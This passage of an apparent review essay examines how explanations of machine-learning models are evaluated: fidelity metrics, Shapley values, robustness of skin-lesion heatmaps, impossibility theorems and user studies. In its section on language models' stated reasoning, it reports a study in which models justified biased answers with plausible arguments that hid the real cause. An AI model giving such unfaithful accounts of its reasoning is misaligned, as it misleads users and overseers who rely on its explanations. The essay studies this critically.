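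Adebayo and colleagues presented their checks as a first step in choosing a method, and the criticism is consistent with that use. A method whose output hardly depends on the weights cannot help anyone find a fault in them. But passing the checks is weak evidence of fidelity. A program that turned the weights into random-looking scores would pass easily, because its output would change completely with every new model.

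### Why the tests disagree

These tests often give different results. The gradient passed Adebayo and colleagues' checks but did worse than random removal on ROAR. Guided backpropagation failed those checks, yet the best results on ROAR's bird dataset came from squaring its noisy maps or taking their variance.

The tests that remove features disagree among themselves as well. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four on-off features and a score of 20 when all are on. Turning off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations of this score:

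| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But when only the two features it ranks highest are on, the score is just 1, because this model depends on combinations of features. Removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19, far more than the 3 points expected from their separate effects.

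Fidelity metrics also disagree on real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular metrics correlated only weakly with each other and that the method ranked highest by one was often ranked lowest by another. *DocXEval* (2026) compared metrics on models that read documents. Five of them agreed strongly, but the infidelity and monotonicity metrics did not correlate with any of the others. The agreement among the five is only mildly reassuring, because tests that remove features in similar ways can share errors.

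Shanklin and colleagues argue that we should expect such disagreement, because a list of scores comes with no definition of what the scores mean. A reader can take the list as a prediction of how changing each feature would affect the output, as a ranking of the features, or as a set of features sufficient to produce the output. Each reading needs a different test, and the right one depends on how people will use the explanation.

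They apply this to credit, where a United States lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method gives the short history and the heavy use 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

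Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can miss factors that act together. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, then fixing only one changes nothing, so the ranking gives neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a lender should treat such combinations. They do think the lender should compare the applicant with one who only just qualified, because the notice is meant to show where the application fell short.

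I find this persuasive for explanations with a known use. It also means that a fidelity figure, such as the 100% local fidelity that Saarela and Geogieva report on skin images, is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which test produced it.

### One combined score

A single number for the quality of an explanation would make methods easy to compare. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a Trust Score, which by default is half robustness and half fidelity. They tested it on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. They measure robustness by adding random noise to the input. Their formula for fidelity is

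$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the input with its $k$ highest-ranked features replaced by averages and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They average this over the top 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features.

If removing the top features changes nothing, the fraction in the formula is 0 and the score is 1. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret a value near 1 the opposite way, as a sign that removing those features noticeably changes the prediction. Their published results follow the formula, since most of the scores fall as more features are removed. For the neural network, LIME gets 0.984 for its top three features, which by the formula means that removing them changed the output by only about 1.6%. Ralinirina and colleagues take this score as proof that the features are important.

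The error changes the ranking. The table below uses the published figures for the neural network, and "corrected" fidelity is 1 minus the published value. The last row is a hypothetical constant explanation whose top ten features have no effect on the network. For this row, removing 41 or 82 features is assumed to have the same effect as it does under SHAP's ranking.

| Explanation | Robustness | Fidelity as published | Trust Score as published | Corrected fidelity | Corrected Trust Score |
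|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The correction puts SHAP ahead of LIME, but the constant explanation ranks first with or without it, because its perfect robustness makes up for its lack of fidelity. Multiplying the two corrected scores would put SHAP first, at 0.16, but the constant explanation (0.11) would still score higher than LIME (0.09). A safer rule is to require a minimum level of fidelity before counting robustness, and to report both figures.

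Even a corrected score can be hard to interpret. For XGBoost, one of the other models, fidelity was about 0.62 whether Ralinirina and colleagues removed 3 features or 82. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence and conclude that the score can no longer be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. But fidelity would also stay constant if the top three features included everything that mattered to the prediction, in which case both SHAP and LIME did well. Removing three features at random would help to show which interpretation is right.

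### Reasons that language models state

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader may take that text as an explanation of the answer. The tests above don't apply to it directly, because the text doesn't score input features. Researchers can instead add something to the prompt that pushes the model towards one answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), for example by arranging sample questions so that the correct option was always the first. The models became more likely to choose the first option, but they justified it with plausible arguments that left out the pattern. Those models are several generations old, so the result shows that stated reasoning can be unfaithful but not how often this happens in current models. The test can show that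 reasoning is incomplete, but it can't show that reasoning is accurate, because text that mentions the added influence may still be wrong about everything else.

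## Three criteria applied to a skin cancer classifier

Saarela and Geogieva measured stability, robustness and fidelity together on one network that classifies skin lesions. Patients might one day photograph a mole and get a diagnosis from such a system, and they and their dermatologists would want to know the reason for it. In 2022 the two researchers knew of no other study that had compared explanations of skin cancer classifiers numerically.

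### The images and the network

The photographs come from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 magnified skin images that a university clinic in Vienna and a practice in Queensland gathered over 20 years. They cover seven types of lesion, with counts ranging from 6,705 images of ordinary moles to 115 of dermatofibromas, which are benign lumps. Saarela and Geogieva trained a fairly small neural network, with about 15 million weights, and set aside 2,003 images for testing.

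The network classified 80% of the test images correctly. Saarela and Geogieva cite about 64% for human experts on this dataset. But a program that called every lesion a mole would be right on 67% of the collection, so these figures are little help in judging whether the network or the experts are better at finding cancer. The network also favoured moles, the largest class. In each of the other six classes, its most confident mistake was to call the lesion a mole.

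### What they measured

Saarela and Geogieva explained every test image with integrated gradients and with LIME. To measure stability, they ran each method twice on the same image with the same settings and counted how often the two explanations were identical. They measured robustness with the Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, so smaller values are better. For this, they compared test images of the same class rather than altering any images. Fidelity was the share of images for which the surrogate model predicted the same class as the network.

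Integrated gradients scored 100% for stability and LIME scored 0%. Both scored 100% for fidelity. Saarela and Geogieva concluded that integrated gradients was also more robust, while LIME's pictures looked somewhat more intuitive.

Only LIME uses random samples, and the stability test counts any difference between two explanations as a failure. Two explanations that differ only in the sixth decimal place fail, as do two that highlight opposite halves of a lesion. The scores therefore don't show how large the differences are, which a dermatologist would want to know.

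Saarela and Geogieva judged intuitiveness themselves, without asking dermatologists or patients. They thought that integrated gradients picked out the shape of the lesion, and that LIME seemed more intuitive because it used more of the image. But LIME scores whole patches, so it tends to colour larger areas whatever the network does. A study of 76 dermatologists, summarised in *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026), found that heatmaps helped them make more accurate diagnoses.

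### The text and the table disagree

Saarela and Geogieva write that the Lipschitz value was smaller, and therefore better, for integrated gradients in every class. Their table has the smaller value under LIME in every class:

| Lesion type | Images in HAM10000 | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moles (melanocytic nevi) | 6,705 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 |
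| Benign keratosis-like lesions | 1,099 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |
| Actinic keratoses | 327 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |
| Vascular lesions | 142 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |

The values for integrated gradients are between 1.6 and 6 times as large as LIME's. In the caption to their plot of the results for basal cell carcinoma, Saarela and Geogieva call integrated gradients clearly more robust, although its value in the table is 0.0010 and LIME's is 0.0004. The publisher's page and the archived copy of the article have the same text, table and caption, and neither shows a correction.

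The article doesn't establish which version is right, so it can't support a ranking of the two methods on robustness. The abstract repeats the conclusion that integrated gradients is better, and anyone who reads only the abstract will not notice the problem. The problem does not affect the stability and fidelity results.

### Different lesions instead of altered images

Even with a correct table, the comparison would not measure robustness in the usual sense. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare real examples, they use only those close to the input, but Saarela and Geogieva treat all test images of one class as naturally similar. Two melanomas can differ in size, colour and position, and when they do, good explanations should differ too. The network also misclassifies a fifth of the test images, so some images of the same class must have received different predictions.

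Large distances between images also make the ratio small. The network's input has 90,000 numbers (200 by 150 pixels in three colours). If these run from 0 to 1 and two photographs of melanomas typically differ by 0.2 in each number, the photographs are $0.2\sqrt{90{,}000}=60$ apart. If each explanation has a length of 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared scores) and the two have nothing in common, they are $\sqrt2$ apart, and the ratio is only 0.024. An invisible change of 0.01 in each number moves an image by only 3. If that changed the explanation just as completely, the ratio would be 0.47. The ratio can therefore be small for images that are far apart even if invisible noise completely changes the explanations.

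The number of images in a class also affects its value, because the formula takes the largest ratio between an image and any of its neighbours, and an image with more neighbours has more chances of a high ratio. If the test set has the same proportions as the whole collection, it contains about 1,340 moles and 23 dermatofibromas. This difference may partly explain why moles have the highest value in the table for both methods.

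### The scale of the scores

Dividing all of LIME's scores by ten would make its Lipschitz value ten times better. It would not change the order of the patches or any picture whose colours are scaled to the largest score.

Integrated gradients and LIME have no common scale by default. If a lesion covers 10,000 pixels and adds 0.5 to the probability of melanoma, integrated gradients might divide the 0.5 evenly among the pixels, which gives each one 0.00005 and the whole explanation a length of 0.005. LIME might treat the lesion as one patch with a coefficient of 0.5, for a length of 0.5. Copying that coefficient onto every pixel to draw a map would increase the length to 50. All three versions give the lesion the same importance, but their lengths differ by a factor of up to 10,000, and their Lipschitz values can differ just as much. Saarela and Geogieva do not mention rescaling or how they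 turned LIME's patches into a list of numbers.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that this makes such measures hard to compare across methods. They describe relative stability, an alternative by Agarwal and colleagues that uses percentage changes in the scores and the input. This removes the units but gives tiny scores a lot of influence. A pixel whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and image explanations often contain thousands of scores near zero.

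Another option is to divide each explanation by its own length before comparing:

$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

*FRInGe* (2026) uses this formula, with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero, and reports the largest ratio over ten slightly altered copies of each image. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) also rescales explanations to a length of 1, and uses 50 copies. Dividing all the scores by ten then has no effect, but the measure also misses real changes in size, since an explanation whose scores all fall by half looks unchanged. Rescaling does not remove the difference in detail between a map of patches and a map of pixels.

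### Agreement on the predicted class

Saarela and Geogieva gave integrated gradients 100% for fidelity by default, because the method uses the original network and not a surrogate. But the method can still misrepresent what the network uses. With a black baseline, for example, the darkest parts of a melanoma get scores near zero even if the network relies on them. Saarela and Geogieva do not state which baseline they used.

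For LIME, they did run a test, and the surrogate predicted the network's class for all 2,003 images, including the ones the network got wrong. This test is easy to pass, because a surrogate that gives melanoma a probability of 51% agrees with a network that gives it 99%. LIME also fits a new surrogate to each image, so each one could always return the network's output for the original image, whatever the patches. These surrogates would agree with the network on all 2,003 images, but their explanations would give every patch a weight of zero.

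The deletion test would be stricter. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, warns that a heatmap may match a lesion's location even though altering that region hardly affects the prediction. It compared seven methods and, like Picard and colleagues, found that the methods' ranking can depend on how the tester alters the image.

The firm results are therefore limited to one network, on which LIME never repeated an explanation exactly and its surrogates always matched the predicted class. Saarela and Geogieva note that they tested only one dataset and a few methods and measures. Their study compares methods empirically and does not offer a theory of explanation. They took the three criteria from earlier work and do not argue that a method which meets all three has explained the diagnosis. They also leave open which explanation a system should show when several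 conflict.

### Later studies of skin lesions

Numerical tests of explanations remained uncommon around the time of this study. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila, 2024) reviewed 42 studies from 2020 to 2023 that explained neural networks for skin images. Only nine evaluated the explanations numerically, most often by checking how many of the pixels marked as important lay inside the lesion, which measures plausibility rather than fidelity.

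Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues then applied seven methods to a network that separates melanomas from benign lesions. Most of the pixel and patch methods, including LIME and SHAP, highlighted things such as ruler marks, gel bubbles and coloured patches. Rulers can help a network identify cancers. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) explains that doctors measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside cancers.

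One of the seven methods, CME, imitates the network with a decision tree built on 25 concepts from dermatology, such as streaks and blue areas. A doctor can follow the tree's path to a diagnosis, but the tree has no branch for rulers, so it cannot show that the network uses them. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.88 for CME and an error of 11.83% for another method, ICE, and conclude that around 10% of explanations are incorrect. The figures don't support that conclusion, because neither measures the share of explanations that are incorrect. The 0.88 is an AUC, which measures how well the tree's scores rank cases, and the 11.83% measures the size of a mismatch with the network.

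Attia and Mukherjee came closer to a real robustness test on HAM10000. They added noise too faint to see to 3,000 training images and compared the Grad-CAM maps before and after. The average structural similarity was 0.758, where 1 means identical, and 24.8% of the images fell below their threshold of 0.7. They interpret a shift in the highlighted area as a sign that the network is tracking something other than the lesion. But the highlighted area can also shift within the lesion. Their procedure also includes no check on whether the prediction stayed the same.

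They also flagged 52% of the images for bias towards the background, because more than 40% of the importance lay near the edge of the picture. How worrying this is depends on how wide a border counts as the edge. A border that takes up 20% of the picture on each side covers 64% of its area, so even a map that spread importance evenly would exceed the 40% limit.

Attia and Mukherjee used explanation maps to cut out each lesion, then placed it on synthetic skin of various tones so that a retrained network would rely less on the background. They made the cut-outs using maps from Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients, but the robustness scores they report are for Grad-CAM maps.

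A chest X-ray study gives a reason to doubt that such scores carry over from one method to another. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much explanations changed while three networks underwent further training. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after. The table shows the average overlap between the areas highlighted at the two points, where 1 means the same area:

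| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The top two networks swap places between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, even though the two methods are closely related. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which overstates it, since ResNet50V2 is last with both methods. They tested changes to the network and not to the image, so the result does not transfer directly to skin photographs. It still makes Attia and Mukherjee's Grad-CAM scores weak evidence about the maps they used to cut out the lesions.

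## Proofs that desirable properties can conflict

Experiments like the one on the skin cancer network can show that a particular method does badly, but they can't rule out a better one. Since 2022, researchers have proved that no method can satisfy certain combinations of requirements for explanations. Each proof rests on assumptions about the model, the question and the form of the explanation, and changing one of these is often enough to avoid the conflict.

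### Useful advice without sudden jumps

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some models no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. When someone wants a different decision from a model, recourse is a change they are able to make that would achieve it. An attribution is recourse sensitive if everyone who has recourse can find some by moving in the direction of their attribution scores, whatever the size of the scores. It is continuous if it never jumps as the input changes gradually.

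One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. Let $x$ be how much lighter the background is than the person, on a scale where the website accepts the picture when $|x|$ is at least 1. Suppose an applicant can change $x$ by at most 1.2 by editing the picture.

At $x=-0.5$, only a move to the left (a darker background) succeeds, because a move to the right gets no further than 0.7. At $x=0.5$, only a move to the right succeeds. A recourse-sensitive score must therefore be negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5, and if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. But every applicant in between can succeed, since moving left works up to $x=0.2$ and moving right works from $x=-0.2$. So at least one applicant who could succeed gets a score of zero, which points in neither direction.

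The table shows the explanations that several methods give for a model that outputs $|x|$. SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Integrated gradients uses a baseline of 0, and Shapley values with that baseline give the same result because there is only one feature. The counterfactual column gives the smallest successful change.

| $x$ | Moves that succeed | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Counterfactual |
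|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Left | −1 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| −0.01 | Either | −1 | −0.08 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| 0 | Either | Undefined | 0 | 0 | −1 or 1 |
| 0.01 | Either | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | Right | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gradient and the counterfactual always point in a useful direction but are discontinuous at zero. SmoothGrad is continuous and fails only at zero, but applicants near zero get such small scores that they may think brightness hardly matters. Integrated gradients is also continuous, but its scores are never negative, and they point the wrong way for every applicant between −1 and −0.2, or 40% of the range of rejected pictures. The theorem shows only that a continuous method must fail somewhere, and a real method can fail over a much wider range.

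Fokkema and colleagues also applied LIME, SHAP and gradient methods to artificial profile pictures. For one rejected picture, every method gave all the pixels the same score. Making the whole picture lighter or darker leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these explanations offered recourse.

The conflict depends on how far applicants can move. If the limit were 0.9, nobody between −0.1 and 0.1 could succeed, so the score could safely pass through zero there. If the limit were 2, every rejected applicant could succeed by moving left, so a constant negative score would work. For a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues show that the conflict can be avoided exactly when the people who still need a change can be separated into those the score directs left and those it directs right, with no point where the two groups touch.

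Their general theorem covers any limit on how far people can move and any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. The goal must sometimes be achievable, and doing nothing must not always be enough to achieve it. The proof constructs a model whose outputs, along a line through the space of inputs, are low in the middle and high on both sides, much like those of the website's model. This shows that a problematic model exists for each such goal, though many other models may cause no trouble. But the required shape is common, and even $f(x)=x^2$ has it.

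A developer who can choose the model can avoid the conflict by making the set of accepted inputs convex, so that a straight line between any two accepted inputs stays in the set. Each input then has only one nearest accepted input, which changes continuously with it. The loan rule that requires the lower rating to be at least 0.51 has a convex accepted set. Under this rule, the two applicants with swapped ratings get opposite advice, but the advice differs no more than their ratings do.

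Another option is to describe the input differently, for example by its contrast $|x|$. "Increase the contrast" is then correct for every rejected picture, although the applicant still has to work out how. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of options instead of one list of scores. Applicants near zero would then see both moves. The set would still change suddenly at −0.2, where the second move comes within reach, but the first move would remain valid.

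If none of these is possible, Fokkema and colleagues prioritize recourse over continuity. That seems right for applicants, since consistent advice is no use if it doesn't work. The theorem is no reason to abandon attribution for other purposes, such as debugging the website's check.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* what a reader can learn from a feature's score about the effect of small changes to that feature. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. As before, a method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, or its average output if the baseline is a whole dataset. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$,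 it gives feature $j$ the same score as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. The functions $f_j$ can be nonlinear.

Integrated gradients and the most common form of SHAP are complete and linear, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are not. This form of SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

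Two models each use a single feature, which has a baseline of 0 and a value of 1 for the applicant. As the feature goes from 0.8 to 1.2, the first model's output rises from 0.8 to 1.2, while the second's falls from 1.2 to 0.8. Both models output 1 for the applicant. If both also output 1 at the baseline, completeness requires the feature's score to be $1-1=0$ in each model, even though increasing the feature near the applicant's value raises one output and lowers the other. A third model might output 1 throughout this range but 0 at the baseline. Its feature gets a score of 1, although small changes to the applicant's value have no effect.

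The general proof uses the same idea. It keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant unchanged and alters the model farther away until the baseline output produces any desired score. This requires a baseline that extends outside the applicant's neighbourhood and a class of models flexible enough to include the altered ones, such as neural networks with ReLU units.

Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the worst-case model of the first kind, and sensitivity is the same for the second kind. For any complete and linear method, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

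$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1. The theorem affects two common uses of attributions: deciding whether to raise or lower a feature, and checking whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

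Ordinary training may never produce these worst-case models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the average over a simple family, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at $x=1$ the score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. This result depends heavily on the baseline. Their proof uses a baseline with an average of zero, a condition missing from the formal statement. With $n=2$ and a baseline of 0.8, which meets the stated conditions, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models.

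Their experiments used networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. The researchers changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded the effect, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

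The poor result on whether to raise or lower a feature comes partly from the experiment's rule, which was to raise a feature if its score was above some threshold. This rule can fail even for a linear model. If the output is three times a person's income, measured from the average, someone one unit below average gets a score of −3, and with a threshold of zero the rule would lower their income. Dividing the score by the distance from the baseline, −1, gives the correct slope of 3. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this explanation because the distance from the baseline is then never negative. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because others use scores this way, so the experiment is a fair test of that practice, but it doesn't show that the scores contain no information.

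Switching to another method with similar properties is unlikely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that methods which satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. A user who cares only about sufficiently small changes to the input can use the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always reliably detects whether the output responds to such changes.

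For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. In their example, ten pixels form a watermark and the model's output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect an effect of at least 1% with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. By the same formula, five runs would be enough for one feature. These tests are practical when the user has a specific question, but they can't replace a general summary of the model.

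Integrated gradients and SHAP are still valid ways to divide up the difference from a baseline under the theorem. In the example with the rising and falling models, zero is the correct attribution for that difference, but it is a mistake to read it as the effect of small changes.

### A simple explanation cannot fit everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all approximate the original model with a linear one. The methods differ in how they alter the input and how they measure the approximation's error. The gradient makes tiny changes, SmoothGrad adds noise, integrated gradients scales the whole input down, and LIME and Kernel SHAP switch features off. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation do not work this way.

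Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns how well any such simple model can imitate a complicated one. Let $G$ be the class of simple models, and let $\ell$ measure the error of a simple model $g$ on input $x$. The distance from $f$ to the class is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve:

$$d(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\max_x \ell(f,g,x)$$

However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,G)$. This is because the explanation is a member of $G$, so its error must reach $d(f,G)$ for some input, and the bound holds in any neighbourhood that includes this input.

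For the profile pictures, with $|x|$ as the output and $x$ between −1 and 1, the best straight line is flat at 0.5 and is never off by more than 0.5. The gradient at $x=0.5$ corresponds to the line $g(x)=x$, which is exact for every picture with a lighter background but gives −1 instead of 1 at $x=-1$, an error of 2.

The theorem is very general but quite weak. The second neighbourhood may be far from the input, where nobody needs the explanation to work. If the original model is in the simple class, the distance is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. It does show that we can't call one explanation the best without saying which changes to the input it should cover.

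Like Picard and colleagues, Han and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depends on how the tester alters the input. On a neural network that predicted life expectancy, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best when the researchers replaced the least important features with zeros, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the researchers added noise.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the original model when that model is simple enough. For a linear model with continuous features, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, while integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP return each weight multiplied by the input. They count the second result as a failure. But a lender who wants to know how much each rating contributed to a score needs that product, so whether this principle selects the right method also depends on what the user wants to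 know.

### Shapley values and sufficient features

Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have developed a logical criticism of SHAP based on a different idea of importance. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) calls a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

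*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and reports that a relevant feature can get a score of zero. These results concern exact Shapley values, so estimating the values with more samples would not fix the problem.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a very small example. With one choice of its free parameter, the model is:

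| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Consider the input (1, 1). Fixing feature 1 guarantees an output of 1.0, while fixing feature 2 leaves it open. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore feature 1 alone, and feature 2 is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.9 when neither feature is known, 1.0 when only feature 1 is known, and 1.1 when only feature 2 is known. The SHAP scores follow from the two possible orders:

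| Order | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| Feature 2 first | 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1 | 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0 | 0.1 |

Feature 1 determines the output but gets a score of zero because its two contributions cancel, and the irrelevant feature 2 gets all the credit. The scores also mislead someone who wants to change the output, since changing feature 1 alone moves it from 1.0 to 1.2, while changing feature 2 alone does nothing.

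Létoffé and colleagues answer the possible objection that such examples are artificial by saying that there are arbitrarily many of them, including models whose outputs change smoothly. The problem is therefore not limited to strange functions, but this does not show how often it occurs in models that people use.

The example also depends on all inputs being equally likely. If feature 2 equals 1 more often, with the two features still independent, the score of feature 1 is no longer exactly zero. Once feature 2 equals 1 in more than three-quarters of cases, feature 1 has the larger absolute score and the misranking disappears.

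Another reply is that there are several versions of Shapley values. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that the many counterexamples are already enough evidence, but does not address the other versions directly. In this example, switching to a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first, but a baseline of (0, 1) gives scores of −0.2 and 0, which is the right ranking. According to the same paper, counting only the smallest sufficient sets makes no difference to its conclusions.

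A better defence of SHAP is that it was never meant to measure sufficiency. It averages how much the expected output changes as each feature becomes known, and the scores of 0 and 0.1 are correct for that purpose. This justifies the calculation, but not the common habit of reading the top feature as the one that decided the outcome. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion, that Shapley values suit their proposed uses only in narrow settings.

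Sufficient sets have drawbacks too. The guarantee must hold for every combination of values, including ones that never occur in practice, such as a high income with almost no tax. Features are also classed only as relevant or irrelevant, so one with a tiny effect on a numerical output can count as much as one with a large effect. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that finding such sets can take a lot of computation. An auditor who needs a guarantee may accept these drawbacks, while someone who wants to know how an applicant differs from the average may still prefer SHAP.

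### One ranking for several models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it orders every pair of features.

In the tax example, a faithful ranking puts income first for the model that uses only income, and tax first for the model that uses only tax. A single ranking for both models has to be wrong about one of them, unless it ranks income and tax equally.

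The core proof is four lines long and assumes little more than that equally good models can rank the features differently. A proof-checking program has verified it, so a logical error is unlikely, but the proof does not show how often a given lender's models will rank features differently. A lender that uses only one model can give up stability and report that model's ranking. A researcher who wants to know what predicts repayment can give up completeness and report a tie between income and tax, since the data gives no basis for ranking one above the other.

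## Whether people can understand and use the explanations

An explanation can be stable, robust and faithful and still be useless to the person who receives it. An engineer may know that each Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, but a loan applicant could easily mistake the values for percentages or for the amounts by which to improve.

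Comprehensibility is the degree to which a given person can understand an explanation and use it correctly, so it depends on the reader and the task. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) argue that nobody can measure it directly. They want to judge interpretability by users' behaviour rather than by the intuition of the person who built the model. A designer can vary the number of features or hide the model's weights, and a researcher can then measure what people can do with the model.

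Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but a study only has to choose something to measure. Four choices are common:

| What the study measures | Typical question or task | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Which of these explanations do you prefer? | People can like a false explanation |
| Feeling of understanding | How well do you understand the prediction? | People can be confident and wrong |
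| Predicting the model | What will the model output for this new case? | People can predict an error without seeing that it is one |
| Deciding better | Make the decision with and without the explanation | The result also depends on how good the model is |

The first two are opinions, which are easy to collect with a questionnaire. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 user studies and earlier surveys. One of those surveys found that questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust.

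### How few papers involve people at all

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested a test on people, and 16 of those were off topic. Suh and colleagues read the other 237 and found some kind of human evaluation in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

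The true share is probably considerably higher. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentions only "a user study with 40 participants". The collection also includes any paper whose title or abstract mentions explainable AI, whether or not it proposes a new method. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five tested explanations on users.

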